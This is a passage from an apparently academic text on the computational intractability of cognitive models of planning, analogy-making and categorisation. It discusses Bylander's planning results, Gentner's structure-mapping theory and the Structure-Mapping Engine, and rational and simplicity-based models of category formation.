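The easy method works because the table has room for every block, any clear block can be moved there, and leaving a block there never puts a goal out of reach. Gupta and Nau changed the rules to test how much depends on these conditions. If blocks differ in size and none can stand on a smaller one, all the results still hold as long as the table is large. If the table has room for only a few stacks but all blocks are the same size, finding some plan is still easy. With both changes at once, the blocks world includes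 the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which the shortest plan for p disks has 2^p − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 moves for twenty disks. Even writing down the plan therefore takes exponential time.

The STRIPS format doesn't guarantee anything like a table. Actions can be irreversible, like frying an egg, and can use up things that a later step needs. Accepting a plan even a thousand times as long as the shortest doesn't help in general either. A method that always found such a plan when one existed would also determine whether any plan exists, which is already a PSPACE-complete problem.

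As with logical formulas, typical planning problems may be easier than the worst case. Lipovetzky, a planning researcher, wrote that the planning programs of his time solved most of the standard test domains in a few seconds, but that they searched extensively on some problems that should need almost no search. One example is stacking blocks from the table into one tower in a given order. A person sees at once that the tower has to be built from the bottom up. So the problems that are hard for a particular program are not always hard in theory.

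### Planning under uncertainty

In STRIPS, the planner knows the start state and exactly what each action will do. When these are uncertain, the usual model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Its input includes the probability of each outcome of an action, the probability of each observation in each state, and how good or bad the outcomes are. The output is a policy that specifies what to do after every possible series of observations to get the best expected result.

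Someone who doesn't know which of ten conditions are true has up to 1,024 possible states to consider. If she then makes twenty observations with two possible results each, a complete policy has to cover more than a million sequences of results.

STRIPS problems are hard partly because a short description can stand for a huge number of states. If the input listed every state and the moves between them, planning would amount to finding a route on a map, which takes polynomial time. But Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that under uncertainty, finding the best policy for a limited number of steps is PSPACE-hard even when the input lists every state. Later work showed that without a limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can solve every case.

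### What the restrictions would mean for people

Most of the tractable cases in Bylander's table would make poor theories of human planning. If people could only think about actions with no preconditions, they could never plan to buy eggs before frying them. If they could only think about actions with one effect, they could not take into account that frying eggs also dirties the pan. Bylander notes that interesting domains need actions with several preconditions, and effects that make some things true and others false.

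A limit on the number of goals is more believable, since people may pursue only a few at a time. But this limit makes planning solvable in polynomial time only if each action has at most one precondition. Otherwise, as Bylander points out, a single goal can expand into many subgoals. To serve dinner, a cook needs food, clean plates and a working oven, and each of these may have preconditions of its own.

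Planning would still be intractable if people considered only short plans, for the same reason that choosing pizza toppings is still intractable with a limit of ten. With 900 possible actions, there are about 3.5 × 10^29 sequences of ten. Even if actions have no preconditions, choosing ten whose effects together achieve every goal is a version of the Set Cover problem, which probably isn't fixed-parameter tractable when the parameter is the number of choices. Other parameters may do better. *The Complexity of Planning Revisited* (Bäckström, Chen and colleagues, 2012) re-examines Bylander's restricted cases using parameterized complexity.

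The blocks world suggests that restricting the structure of a whole situation is more promising than restricting single actions. Perhaps people plan well when they have slack like that provided by the table, such as spare time, spare money or the chance to undo a mistake. Researchers could test this by removing the slack, for instance by giving people the same errands with and without time to go back. Bylander mentions a similar idea from Richard Korf, who studied problems in which a planner can achieve the goals one after another without undoing any of them. Many everyday goals seem to be like this.

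There is some evidence that people look for helpful structure when they plan. Gupta and Nau describe a man who lives two miles from a bakery and two miles from a dairy, which are one mile apart. Separate trips would total eight miles, but visiting both in one trip takes only five, because going to one shop brings him closer to the other. They cite a study by Barbara and Frederick Hayes-Roth in which someone thought aloud while planning a day's errands. The person asked which errand was closest and chose that one next, but also revised the plan repeatedly. We can't tell from one transcript how well this approach works or how far it generalises, but it looks more like a search for convenient next steps than for the best plan.

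People's plans also often fail. They miss trains, forget ingredients and run out of money, so a model that always finds a plan when one exists is probably wrong about them, even if it is tractable. A computational-level model must specify which plan or failure each input leads to, so it isn't enough to say that people plan in any domain, though badly. One later approach tries to specify this by assuming that people make the best use of limited thinking time.

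Bylander's conclusion was close to the trade-off that van Rooij and Guest describe. He held, in line with the tractable cognition thesis, that intractable theories can't explain intelligence, but also that restricting a general planner enough to make it run in polynomial time would destroy its generality. He expected the study of general planning to turn into the study of many special kinds of planning, each with its own method. His results support this view for limits on the number and type of preconditions and effects. They leave open whether cooking, travel and burglary all share some property of whole situations that makes planning easy. Bylander called the search for such properties promising, although he had already found negative results about one.

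## Why is finding analogies intractable?

A person who faces an unfamiliar problem may remember a similar one she has already solved and adapt its solution instead of planning from scratch. To do so, she must find an analogy, which means working out which parts of the old problem correspond to which parts of the new one. People find analogies even between very different subjects, such as electric current and flowing water, or companies and armies.

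The best-known theory of this ability is the psychologist Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory. *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) starts from the observation that an analogy can be good even if the two things look nothing alike. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something. Whether they have similar shapes doesn't affect how good the analogy is.

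### The atom and the solar system

Gentner's main example is Ernest Rutherford's comparison of the atom to the solar system. The familiar side, here the solar system, is the base, and the side that needs explaining is the target. A description of either side can contain four kinds of element:

- objects, such as the sun and a planet, or the nucleus and an electron
- attributes, which belong to one object (the sun is yellow)
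- relations, which connect two or more objects (the planet revolves around the sun)
- higher-order relations, which connect other relations (the sun's attraction *causes* the planet to revolve around it)

An analogy between the solar system and the atom pairs the sun with the nucleus and the planet with the electron. It carries over relations, so the electron revolves around the nucleus, but not attributes such as the sun's yellow color. The pairing must meet two conditions to be structurally consistent. First, each element on one side corresponds to at most one on the other. Second, if two relations correspond, the things they connect must also correspond, in the same roles. Pairing the sun with the electron breaks the second condition, because the nucleus would then have to revolve around the electron.

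People still have to choose among the relations. The sun is more massive than the planet and also hotter, but only the first fact carries over to the atom. Gentner proposed that people prefer relations that belong to a connected system, a preference she called systematicity. Mass, distance, attraction and revolution all depend on one another. If the planet were more massive than the sun, for instance, the sun would revolve around it. Temperature is not part of this system. In *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) reports general agreement that people find analogies by aligning relations this way, and cites experiments in which they preferred connected systems to isolated facts.

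As a computational-level model, the theory looks like this:

The *Structure Mapping* problem takes two descriptions as input, a base and a target, each made up of objects, attributes, relations and higher-order relations. The output is the structurally consistent mapping between them with the highest score, where mappings that preserve more higher-order structure score higher.

The rules depend only on the form of the descriptions, not their subject, so the model is domain-general. Whether people use one process for every subject is less certain. Gentner mentions an argument that analogies about causes require different processes from perceptual or mathematical ones, though she and others reply that all these analogies show the same pattern of inferences.

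### Why the best mapping is hard to find

If each side of an analogy has two objects, there are two ways to pair them all. With five objects on each side there are 120 ways, with ten there are 3,628,800, and with fifteen there are about 1.3 × 10^12. The number is larger still if a mapping can leave some elements out, as many analogies do. Van Rooij and colleagues included these partial mappings in their count in the 2008 paper that defined sources of complexity. With six elements on each side there are 13,327 possible mappings, and with eighteen there are more than the number of seconds since the universe began.

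As with sorting, a huge number of possible mappings doesn't prove that finding the best one is hard. We can prove that it is by translating the host's problem of inviting guests who haven't quarrelled into a problem of finding an analogy. The base contains an object for every possible guest, and the relation "gets along with" between every two who haven't quarrelled. The target contains ten seats at a table, with the same relation between every two seats. A mapping that preserves all 45 relations in the target has to pair the ten seats with ten different guests who all get along. Such a mapping exists exactly when the host can invite ten guests who haven't quarrelled. Since the host's problem is NP-hard, finding the best mapping is too.

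The descriptions in this translation contain only one kind of relation, which connects two objects at a time, and no higher-order relations. So the intractability doesn't come from the deep structure emphasised in the theory. The target is also small, but this doesn't help much when the base is large, for the same reason that choosing ten pizza toppings from a thousand is hard.

### Which features of the descriptions matter?

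The designers of the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), a program based on Gentner's theory, suspected that analogies are harder to compute when the descriptions being compared are flat, meaning that they have few layers of relations. SME took longer to compare a composer to a general than to compare the atom to the solar system, even though the descriptions in both examples have 9 to 11 elements each. In the slower example, a composer controls an orchestra as a general controls an army, and a drum is part of the percussion section as a cannon is part of the artillery. These descriptions have only one layer of relations, while those of the atom and solar system have several.

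Van Rooij and colleagues proved that this guess was wrong. If we take any two flat descriptions that are hard to match and add the same deeply nested relations to both, whose names occur nowhere else, the descriptions are no longer flat, but matching their original parts is as hard as before.

They found that the number of objects does matter. If each side has few objects, an algorithm can try every pairing of them. For each pairing, it checks which relations correspond, then which relations between those relations correspond, and so on. Each check is fast, so the running time explodes only when the number of objects grows. The atom example has two objects on each side and the composer example has six, which seemed to explain the difference.

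*What Does (and Doesn't) Make Analogical Problem Solving Easy?* (Wareham, Evans and van Rooij, 2011) extended these results. The table combines results from both papers, counting attributes as relations.

| Features that stay small | Enough to make the problem fixed-parameter tractable? |
|---|---|
| Number of objects on both sides | Yes |
| Number of relations on both sides | Yes |
| Number of kinds of relation, and how often each kind occurs | Yes |
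| Size of one description, and how often each kind of relation occurs | Yes |
| Size of one description, layers of relations, things each relation connects, and number of kinds of relation | No |
| Layers of relations, things each relation connects, and how often each kind of relation occurs | No |
| Flatness | No |

The second row corrects the 2008 paper, which listed the number of relations among the features that don't help. Wareham and colleagues traced this to a typing error. The correction weakens the explanation of the composer example, which has only five relations on each side. Three of them are "part of" and the other two occur once each, so there are only six ways to pair them all up by name. Each pairing determines which objects correspond, so an algorithm that starts from the relations would solve the example quickly despite its six objects. The number of objects is a source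 of complexity, but that doesn't imply that this analogy is hard.

There is evidence that working memory lets people relate only a few things at once, but the table shows that this limit alone doesn't make finding analogies tractable. Limiting the number of objects would, but the limit would have to be low if people tried every pairing. At the textbook's rate of 100 combinations a second, six objects take 7 seconds, eight take nearly 7 minutes and ten take 10 hours. An analogy between two wars can easily involve ten countries and generals. Perhaps people compare such cases a piece at a time, but then the theory has to specify how they choose the pieces.

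A limit on how often relations repeat may be more realistic. Wareham and colleagues conjecture that even a large description may use each kind of relation only a few times. A story about betrayal probably contains one or two betrayals, whereas a description of a network of friends repeats "is a friend of" throughout. Researchers could test this by checking whether people find analogies more slowly or less accurately when descriptions of equal length contain more repetition.

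A limit on objects or repetition restricts the form of the descriptions but not their subject, so it can apply to descriptions of atoms or of armies. Wareham and colleagues see such limits as an alternative to the common views that no cognitive process is domain-general and that domain-general thinking has to take shortcuts to be fast.

### Using an analogy to solve a problem

Mapping is only one step in solving a problem by analogy. In a classic experiment, people have to work out how a doctor can destroy a tumour with radiation when a beam strong enough would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path. It helps to remember a story about a general attacking a fortress. The bridges would collapse under his whole army, so he sends small groups across different bridges at once. The doctor can likewise aim several weak beams at the tumour from different directions.

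To find this solution, a person has to retrieve the fortress story from memory, map it onto the medical problem and carry over the useful part. Wareham and colleagues proved that retrieval and carrying over are also intractable when modeled with structure-mapping theory.

One model of retrieval selects the stored problem whose best mapping to the new problem is the most systematic. Limiting the size of the stored problems doesn't make this tractable, even if memory contains only two. The model also doesn't seem to describe how most people retrieve analogies. Gentner describes a 2015 study by Trench and Minervino, who asked people to argue a point using an analogy. The situation they argued about had the same underlying structure as the plot of a popular film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70% of participants used the film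 in their argument, compared with only 30% when it didn't.

Retrieval by structure may be a better model of experts, who more often retrieve problems with the right structure. One proposal is that experts are fast because they store short, abstract summaries of problems. Wareham and colleagues showed that this explanation is incomplete, because a short summary can still match a long description in a huge number of places. The explanation works if, in addition to the summaries being short, each kind of relation occurs only a few times.

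Carrying over the useful conclusions is hard for a different reason. Finding some consistent mapping that can't be extended is easy, because an algorithm can start with an arbitrary pairing of objects and work upwards. But a detailed base offers far more conclusions than the problem solver needs, and the most systematic mapping doesn't always supply the ones that serve her goal. Wareham and colleagues therefore assumed that people look for the mapping and the useful conclusions together, and proved that this combined search is NP-hard. They acknowledge that experiments still have to test the assumption.

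All these models also assume that two relations match only if they have the same name. "Anna walks to the shop" and "Ben drives to the office" have no relation in common until someone re-describes walking and driving as travelling. A description with twenty relations, each with two possible wordings, has more than a million versions. *A Change for the Better?* gives the first proof that re-describing individual relations is intractable within structure-mapping theory. This might help explain why insight puzzles are hard, since they often require a new way of seeing the problem. But it is difficult to reconcile with everyday analogies, where people seem to re-describe things without effort.

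### How the Structure-Mapping Engine runs quickly

SME first pairs relations that have the same name and rejects pairs whose objects can't correspond. It then combines the remaining matches into larger consistent mappings, scores them with a bonus for connected structure, and carries over relations that are missing from the target. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (Donvito and Lieto, 2026) describes an example in which SME produced three mappings between the solar system and the atom. The best mapping, which paired the sun with the nucleus, scored 6.03, and the worst scored 1.87.

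The difficult step is combining the local matches, because some of them conflict. One might pair the sun with the nucleus and another the sun with the electron. The goal is to find the best set of compatible matches, given that some matches are worth more than others. The original version of SME searched exhaustively for this set, which could take exponential time.

The version in common use is greedy. In its simplest form, a greedy merge starts with the highest-scoring group of matches, then repeatedly adds the highest-scoring group compatible with those already chosen, until nothing more fits. This is fast because it never reconsiders a choice, but it can miss the best mapping. Suppose one group scores 10 and conflicts with two others that score 9 each and are compatible with each other. The greedy merge takes the first group and ends with 10, although the other two would total 18. If ten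 compatible groups of 9 all conflict with the first, it ends with 10 instead of 90.

How often this happens depends on the analogies people consider. Veale and Keane (1997), in *The Competence of Sub-Optimal Theories of Structure Mapping on Hard Analogies*, examined how well such shortcuts work on difficult cases, and van Rooij and colleagues credit them with an early proof that structure mapping is NP-hard. Wareham and colleagues confirm that the greedy version is not guaranteed to find the best mapping, but add that its results agree with those of human participants in various experiments.

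Later tests used CogSketch, a program that turns drawings into relational descriptions and passes them to SME. Donvito and Lieto report that CogSketch solved 44 of 48 problems from Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people complete a pattern of shapes. The four problems it missed were among the six that people found hardest. In another study, 34 people and the program solved twenty geometric analogies, and the program chose the most popular human answer every time. These results depend on how the program describes the drawings as well as on how it matches them, and they don't show that its mappings were the best available.

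Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues (2017) present SME as a model of the process by which people find analogies, so SME isn't necessarily at fault when it misses the best mapping, because people may miss it too. If they do, the two-line model above, in which people find the best mapping, is wrong. The most informative experiments would use analogies for which the greedy mapping and the best mapping differ, and record which one people choose.

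*Practical Optimal-Solution Algorithms for Schema-based Analogy Mapping* shows how to solve one restricted version of the problem exactly, without a shortcut, in time proportional to |T|^1.5 × |B|^2, where |T| and |B| are the sizes of the target and base. With 100 elements on each side, that is about ten million steps, which a modern computer performs in a fraction of a second.

### Who writes the descriptions?

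Before SME can run, someone has to write both descriptions in a logical notation, and this person usually knows which analogy the program is supposed to find. The standard description of the solar system contains only a sun and one planet. Including all eight planets would give nine objects, which can be paired with nine others in 362,880 ways, and moons and comets would add more. The wording also matters, because "the sun attracts the planet" matches "the nucleus attracts the electron" only if the descriptions use the same relation for gravity and electrical attraction.

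Gentner knew that a logician could describe the same situation in many ways. She required the description to reflect how people think about the situation, but her theory doesn't specify how people arrive at that description. David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected to leaving this step out. According to *The computational modeling of analogy making* (2002), they wanted models that build their own descriptions, with the parts of the process interacting as they run. On this view, people decide what is relevant about the solar system partly while comparing it to the atom.

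The objection also affects the complexity results. A limit of six objects makes mapping tractable, but someone first has to pick those six out of everything in the situation. If that choice is intractable, so is analogy-making as a whole, even though mapping is fast. The mapping results don't show whether the choice is tractable, because they apply only once the descriptions exist. CogSketch automates part of the description by extracting spatial relations from drawings, but its users draw the figures and can label what they represent.

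Donvito and Lieto's comparison shows how narrow these programs are. They scored models of analogy and metaphor for generality in five areas: quantitative knowledge, reasoning, vision, language, and sensing and moving. Sensing and moving made up half the score, and the other four areas shared the rest equally. SME scored 0.063 out of 1 because it received half a mark for reasoning and nothing elsewhere. CogSketch and METCL, a metaphor-generating program, each scored 0.125. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, scored 0.5, the most possible without a body. When all five areas counted equally, SME's score rose to 0.1 and the language models' to 0.8.

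These scores measure how many kinds of task a system covers, not how well it performs them or how its running time grows. The language models received full marks for reasoning even though Donvito and Lieto cite a study in which two of them solved fewer than 4 of 40 abstract puzzles. SME's low score is consistent with the domain-generality of structure-mapping theory, which can compare any two subjects that someone has already described. SME got no marks for language because it can't produce those descriptions from ordinary text, so for most subjects a person has to supply them.

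## Why is forming categories intractable?

The Structure-Mapping Engine compares descriptions that already use categories such as "planet", and people have to get those categories from somewhere. Psychologists use "categorisation" for two abilities that pose very different computational problems. The first is assigning an item to a known category, as when a shopper recognises a lemon. The second is working out which categories there are, as when someone sorts a box of unfamiliar shells.

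The second ability may also help people learn category names. Pothos and Chater (2002), in *A simplicity principle in unsupervised human categorization*, note that children and adults often learn a new word from only a few examples. Perhaps they can do this because they group things in natural ways before they hear the label.

### Assigning an item to a known category

Exemplar models assume that people store examples of each category in memory and compare new items to them. The best known is Robert Nosofsky's model from 1986:

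*Exemplar Categorisation*
Input: stored examples, each with features and a category label; a weight for each feature; and a new item.
Output: the probability that the item belongs to each category.

In a simple version, the distance d between two items is the weighted sum of their differences on each feature. Their similarity is e^(−d), which is 1 for identical items and shrinks quickly as the distance grows. The probability that the model calls a new item a lemon is the item's total similarity to the stored lemons, divided by its total similarity to all stored examples. Suppose a fruit is at distances 1 and 2 from two lemons, and 2 and 3 from two limes. Its similarities to the lemons add up to 0.50 and to the limes 0.19, so the model calls it a lemon with a probability of 73%.

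This takes very little time. With 10,000 stored examples and 50 features, the model makes 500,000 comparisons, and doubling the number of examples only doubles the work. The examples could also be diseases or chess openings instead of fruit.

The model only looks like an exception to the trade-off between generality and tractability, because its input already contains the features, the weights and the labelled examples. The right weights depend on the categories, since colour is more useful than size for telling lemons from limes but less useful for telling lemons from grapefruits. In experiments, researchers typically choose the features and estimate the weights from the participants' answers. Prototype models, which compare a new item to one average member of each category, are even faster but need the same kind of input. Image classifiers trained on labelled photographs also start from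 categories that people have chosen.

### How many ways are there to group things?

If nobody supplies the categories, a person has to choose among all the ways of dividing the items into groups, called partitions. Three shells have five partitions: all together, all separate, or any one of the three pairs with the other shell on its own. According to OEIS's *Bell or exponential numbers*, ten items have 115,975 partitions and twenty have 51,724,158,235,372. At the textbook's rate of 100 combinations a second, checking them all would take 19 minutes for ten items and more than 16,000 years for twenty.

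In 1990, the psychologist John Anderson proposed a model that takes all these partitions into account. It predicts an unknown feature of a new item, such as whether a mushroom is poisonous, and treats category labels as just another feature to predict. The model calculates how probable each partition is, given the features observed so far, and what that partition implies about the new item. It then averages the predictions, giving more weight to the more probable partitions.

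A partition's probability depends on how similar the items in each group are and on a general preference for large groups. Sanborn, Griffiths and Navarro (2010), in *Rational approximations to rational models*, give the formula for this preference. The i-th item joins an existing group of M items with probability cM / ((1 − c) + c(i − 1)), and starts a new group with probability (1 − c) / ((1 − c) + c(i − 1)), where c is between 0 and 1 and sets how readily items join existing groups. If c is 0.5 and four shells are in groups of three and one, the fifth shell has a 60% chance of joining the larger group, a 20% chance of joining the smaller one and a 20% chance of starting a new one. The model then adjusts these chances to fit the shell's features. Nobody has to fix the number of categories in advance, because the calculation determines it.

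Anderson avoided computing the full average by using a method that puts each item, as it arrives, in the group that is most probable given the earlier choices, and never moves it again. For twenty items, this requires evaluating at most 210 placements. But Sanborn and colleagues point out that the result depends heavily on the order of the items, whereas the model's predictions don't. The fast method therefore computes a different function from the model's.

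That function may be closer to what people do. Pothos and Chater describe experiments from 1969 in which people who saw all the items together grouped them in similar ways wherever the items lay on the table. When people saw the items one at a time, the order affected how they grouped them. Sanborn and colleagues found that a form of approximate Bayesian inference that tracks only one partition describes human judgements well.

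More than one model fits the classic experiments, though. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (2026) presents a new model and finds that it explains several of them at least as well as Anderson's.

### The simplest grouping

Pothos and Chater propose that people prefer the grouping that gives the shortest description of how similar the items are. The input is a list of comparisons, such as "A and B are more alike than C and D", and the output is the grouping that makes this list shortest to write down.

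An example with ten dots on a page shows how grouping can shorten a description. The dots form 45 pairs, which gives 990 comparisons between two pairs. Each comparison has two possible answers, so listing them all takes 990 bits. If the dots form two clear clusters of five, 20 pairs lie within the clusters and 25 cross between them. By definition, the dots in any pair within a group are taken to be more alike than those in any pair that crosses between groups, so the grouping settles 20 × 25 = 500 comparisons at once. Specifying which dots belong together takes about 9 bits, so the description shrinks from 990 bits to 499. If some of the 500 answers were wrong, listing the exceptions would take extra bits.

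This also determines how many groups there should be. Putting all ten dots in one group leaves no pairs between groups, and putting each dot in its own group leaves no pairs within one, so neither grouping settles any comparisons or shortens the description. The best grouping the researchers found for a page of scattered dots saved only 181 bits, compared with 491 for the two clear clusters, so the model predicts that people will agree much less about how to group the scattered dots. Pothos and Chater report that four experiments confirmed the model's predictions.

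Scoring one grouping is fast, since even a hundred items need only about 12 million comparisons, but finding the best grouping is hard because there are so many. Pothos and Chater used a greedy program that starts with every item on its own and repeatedly merges whichever two groups look best to merge, until no merger shortens the description. They didn't intend the program as a theory of how people search. They claim only that people lean towards simple groupings, even if people don't always find the simplest one.

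Pothos and Chater's model also needs someone to supply the similarities between items, which often depend on what people know. Corkscrews belong together because they all open bottles, however different they look. Children who learn that a person has a spleen are more likely to infer that a worm has one than that a toy monkey does, although the monkey looks more like a person. Pothos and Chater avoided such effects by using abstract shapes, because general knowledge has proved hard to formalise.

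### Which of these problems are provably hard?

Sanborn and colleagues call Anderson's average intractable because the number of partitions grows quickly. As with sorting, that growth doesn't prove that every method is slow. Van Rooij's *How the curse of intractability can be cognitive science's blessing* (2015) also lists categorisation among the capacities with intractable models, but that doesn't show that every model of it is intractable.

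A closely related problem can be proved hard. Suppose a host wants to seat guests at three tables so that nobody shares a table with someone they have quarrelled with. Deciding whether this can be done is a standard NP-complete problem, usually stated as colouring a network with three colours. It becomes a categorisation problem if each guest is an item and two items count as dissimilar when the guests have quarrelled. A fast way to tell whether items can be sorted into three categories, with no dissimilar pair in any of them, would therefore also solve the host's problem quickly.

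With two tables, the problem is easy. The host seats one guest, puts everyone that guest has quarrelled with at the other table, and does the same for each newly seated guest until everyone is seated or two guests who have quarrelled end up at the same table. If none of the remaining guests has quarrelled with anyone seated, the host seats one of them and continues. The problem is already NP-complete with three tables, so limiting people to a few categories doesn't make it tractable.

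This proof doesn't automatically apply to Anderson's model or to Pothos and Chater's, because they score groupings differently. Proving either model intractable would require translating a hard problem into that model's scores. Both are plausibly intractable because there are so many possible partitions, but without such a proof this remains an assumption.

A restriction on the items can make grouping easy. Suppose twenty items differ only in size and each category has to be an unbroken range of sizes. Each of the 19 gaps between neighbours may or may not be a boundary, so there are 524,288 possible groupings. If a grouping's score is the sum of its categories' scores, an algorithm can find the best grouping without checking them all. It only has to score the 210 possible ranges, and it can build the best grouping of the first ten items, for example, from the best groupings of the first nine,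 eight and so on.

People may often simplify the problem by considering only one of the ways in which items differ. Pothos and Close report that people typically do this when they sort items freely. That would help explain how they sort so quickly in the laboratory, but it explains categories such as "dog" or "furniture" poorly, because no single measurable property sets their members apart.

### Why are some rules harder to learn than others?

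Some categories have a definition, like "large and dark" or "either round or striped, but not both". Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, tested whether the length of the definition predicts how hard such a category is to learn. He measured a category's complexity as the number of feature mentions in the shortest logical formula that picks out its members. "Large and dark, or large and light" mentions features four times but means the same as "large", so the category's complexity is 1.

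The 215 participants saw drawings of amoebas whose nuclei varied in three or four ways, such as shape and shading, each with two possibilities. The screen showed every possible amoeba, divided into members and non-members of an invented species. Participants studied the screen, for 10 to 20 seconds in most versions, and then classified the amoebas one by one from memory. Feldman tested 41 types of rule, many more than earlier researchers had.

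People made more errors as the shortest formula got longer. They also did better when the species was the smaller of the two sets. Together, these factors explained about half the variation in accuracy. The second factor may explain why people find "large and dark" easier to learn than "large or dark", which had long been a puzzle because the formulas are equally long. With two features, the first rule picks out one of the four kinds of object and the second picks out three.

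Feldman's study built on a 1961 experiment by Roger Shepard and colleagues, which used six types of rule based on three features, here called a, b and c. Each rule picks out four of the eight possible objects.

| Type | Objects in the category | Formula length in Feldman | Formula length in Szymanik and Verbrugge |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Those without a | 1 | 1 |
| II | Those with both a and b, or neither | 4 | 4 |
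| III | Those with neither a nor c, and those with c but not b | 6 | 4 |
| IV | Those with at most one of the three features | 6 | 5 |
| V | Those that have a if they have both b and c, and otherwise lack it | 6 | 6 |
| VI | Those with none or two of the three features | 10 | 10 |

Shepard's participants found type I easiest, then II, then III, IV and V about equally difficult, and VI hardest. The lengths of Feldman's formulas match this order exactly. But he found the formulas with shortcuts that don't always give the shortest one, and Szymanik and Verbrugge list shorter formulas for types III and IV. With the corrected lengths, type III should be as easy as type II, and types III, IV and V should differ from one another. The difficulty participants had thus matched the lengths found with shortcuts more closely than the true minimum lengths. Six types are too few to show that people use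 similar shortcuts, but the result gives reason to doubt that they find the shortest formula.

The correlation between a concept's difficulty and the length of its formula doesn't show that people search for short formulas. *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (2024) found that large language models also do better on concepts with shorter formulas, although nobody programmed them to search for short formulas.

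### Finding the shortest rule

Finding the shortest formula equivalent to a given one is intractable in general. Any formula that can never be true, however long, is equivalent to a short contradiction such as "a and not a". A fast method for finding the shortest equivalent would therefore also determine whether a formula can be true, and that problem is NP-complete.

Three features give eight objects and 256 possible categories, and four features give 65,536 categories. A computer could work out the shortest formula for each of these categories in advance, but with six features there are already 1.8 × 10^19 categories.

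Outside the laboratory, learners have to find a rule that fits the examples they have met, without a formula to start from and usually without seeing every possible object. Finding the shortest such rule is intractable too, even when the rules are very simple. Suppose a forager knows one edible mushroom with a long list of features, and many poisonous ones that each lack some of them. To exclude a poisonous mushroom, the rule has to mention at least one feature that mushroom lacks. The shortest rule is therefore the smallest set of features that rules out all the poisonous mushrooms, joined by "and". Any instance of the Set Cover problem can be written as a collection of mushrooms like this, so finding the shortest rule is NP-hard.

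Szymanik and Verbrugge suggest that a rule-based model could be made tractable by restricting the language in which people represent categories, for example to formulas without "not". They also mention a 2016 study by Steven Piantadosi and colleagues in which an intractable language fitted people's answers better than a tractable one restricted to if-then rules, though the study didn't cover every tractable language. Another problem is that these restrictions make it easy to check whether a formula can be true, but they don't make it easy to find the shortest rule that fits a set of examples. The mushroom example illustrates this, because the forager's rule uses only "and" and so belongs to all the restricted languages Szymanik and Verbrugge propose.

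Limiting the length of the rule doesn't help much either, for the same reason that planning stays intractable when plans are short. Limiting the number of features does help, because twenty features have only about a million subsets, which a computer can check quickly. The drawings in Feldman's experiment had at most four features, but a forager could consider colour, smell, season, soil, nearby trees and much else. Before she can search for a rule, she has to choose which features to consider. If she wants the fewest that still separate the edible mushroom from the poisonous ones, she faces the same Set Cover problem.

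## Does generality always cost tractability?

General models of planning and analogy are provably intractable, and so are some models of forming categories. Van Rooij and Guest make the broader claim that every existing model of a cognitive capacity is either tractable but limited in its input domain, or domain-general but intractable. They infer that nobody yet has a tractable account of any substantive domain-general capacity, such as reasoning, communication, decision-making, planning, analogy or categorisation. They also see no good reason to expect one from machine learning or anywhere else.

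Anyone can check what past analyses found, but we can infer from them that no tractable account exists only if we also assume that no unanalysed model provides one. Pessimism about future models also needs a reason why generality and tractability should conflict, since theorists may just not have combined them yet.

### How hardness passes from one model to another

Part of the reason is that general models contain narrower ones. In the table of models of choosing pizza toppings, for example, each row includes the row below it as a special case.

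| Model | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Any group of toppings can interact | Intractable |
| Only pairs of toppings can interact | Intractable |
| Only pairs can interact, and at most k toppings are involved | Fixed-parameter tractable for k |
| No toppings interact | Polynomial |

A fast method for one row of the table would also work for every row below it, so if a row is intractable, every row above it is too, as van Rooij explains in her 2015 paper on the "curse of intractability". A proof that choosing is hard when pairs of toppings interact therefore also covers larger groups. But a fast method for toppings that don't interact doesn't show whether one exists for toppings that do. Success with a small laboratory version of an ability is therefore weak evidence that the model will scale up.

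The rule applies only if the two models give the same outputs for the inputs they share. In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) define a very general problem called Rational Action, which takes a person's representation of a situation and a set of possible actions as input and outputs a rational action. They note that this problem has intractable special cases, such as choosing the action with the highest expected utility. However, that special case also defines "rational" as maximizing expected utility. A theory that counts any good enough action as rational would often give a different output, so it needs its own proof of hardness.

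Van Rooij uses the relation between general and special models to explain what a theorist can learn from an intractability result. Suppose people choose toppings well as long as no more than ten interact. The model in the second row is an overgeneralisation: it is right about every choice people can make but also covers choices they can't. The model in the bottom row is an undergeneralisation: it is right about the choices it covers but leaves out some that people can make. If the second-row model turns out to be intractable, the theorist may still have understood the ability correctly and only drawn its limits too widely.

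An intractable model can also be wrong about inputs that people do handle. To check, we can look at how people respond to hard inputs. If they have no reliable way of responding, those inputs are outside the capacity and the model merely covers too many inputs. If they reliably respond differently from the model, the model is wrong. For example, a model in which people find the shortest tour through a set of points is wrong, because people given many points quickly draw tours that are somewhat too long.

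Van Rooij expected many accurate theories to lie close to the border between tractable and intractable models. She thought theorists who restricted an intractable model might find several candidates that were tractable "but still quite domain-general". This view is more hopeful than her later paper with Guest, but the two are compatible, since theorists could have looked for such models without finding any.

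### Does everything have to be searched if anything may be relevant?

The containment rule doesn't explain why covering a wider range of subjects should make a model hard to compute. The philosopher Jerry Fodor offered an explanation in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He distinguished input systems, such as early vision, from the central processes by which people decide what to believe. Input systems are encapsulated, meaning that they can use only a limited store of information, whereas central processes can use anything a person knows.

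Fodor claimed that, in central processes, any belief may turn out to bear on any other, and that some judgements depend on the whole belief system. Someone makes a judgement of the second kind when she asks which of two explanations fits better with everything else she believes. Clark (2002), in *Global Abductive Inference and Authoritative Sources*, gives the example of someone who seems to see a pink elephant hovering over the mantelpiece. To decide what to believe, she may need to consider what she knows about elephants, parties and her own reaction to champagne.

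Fodor supported these claims by comparing everyday thinking to science, where evidence for a theory can come from an unexpected field. Philosophers still dispute the comparison. Tim Fuller and Richard Samuels deny that it is useful. *Fodor on global cognition and scientific inference* replies that everyday thinking is like scientific inference, though not in exactly the way Fodor claimed.

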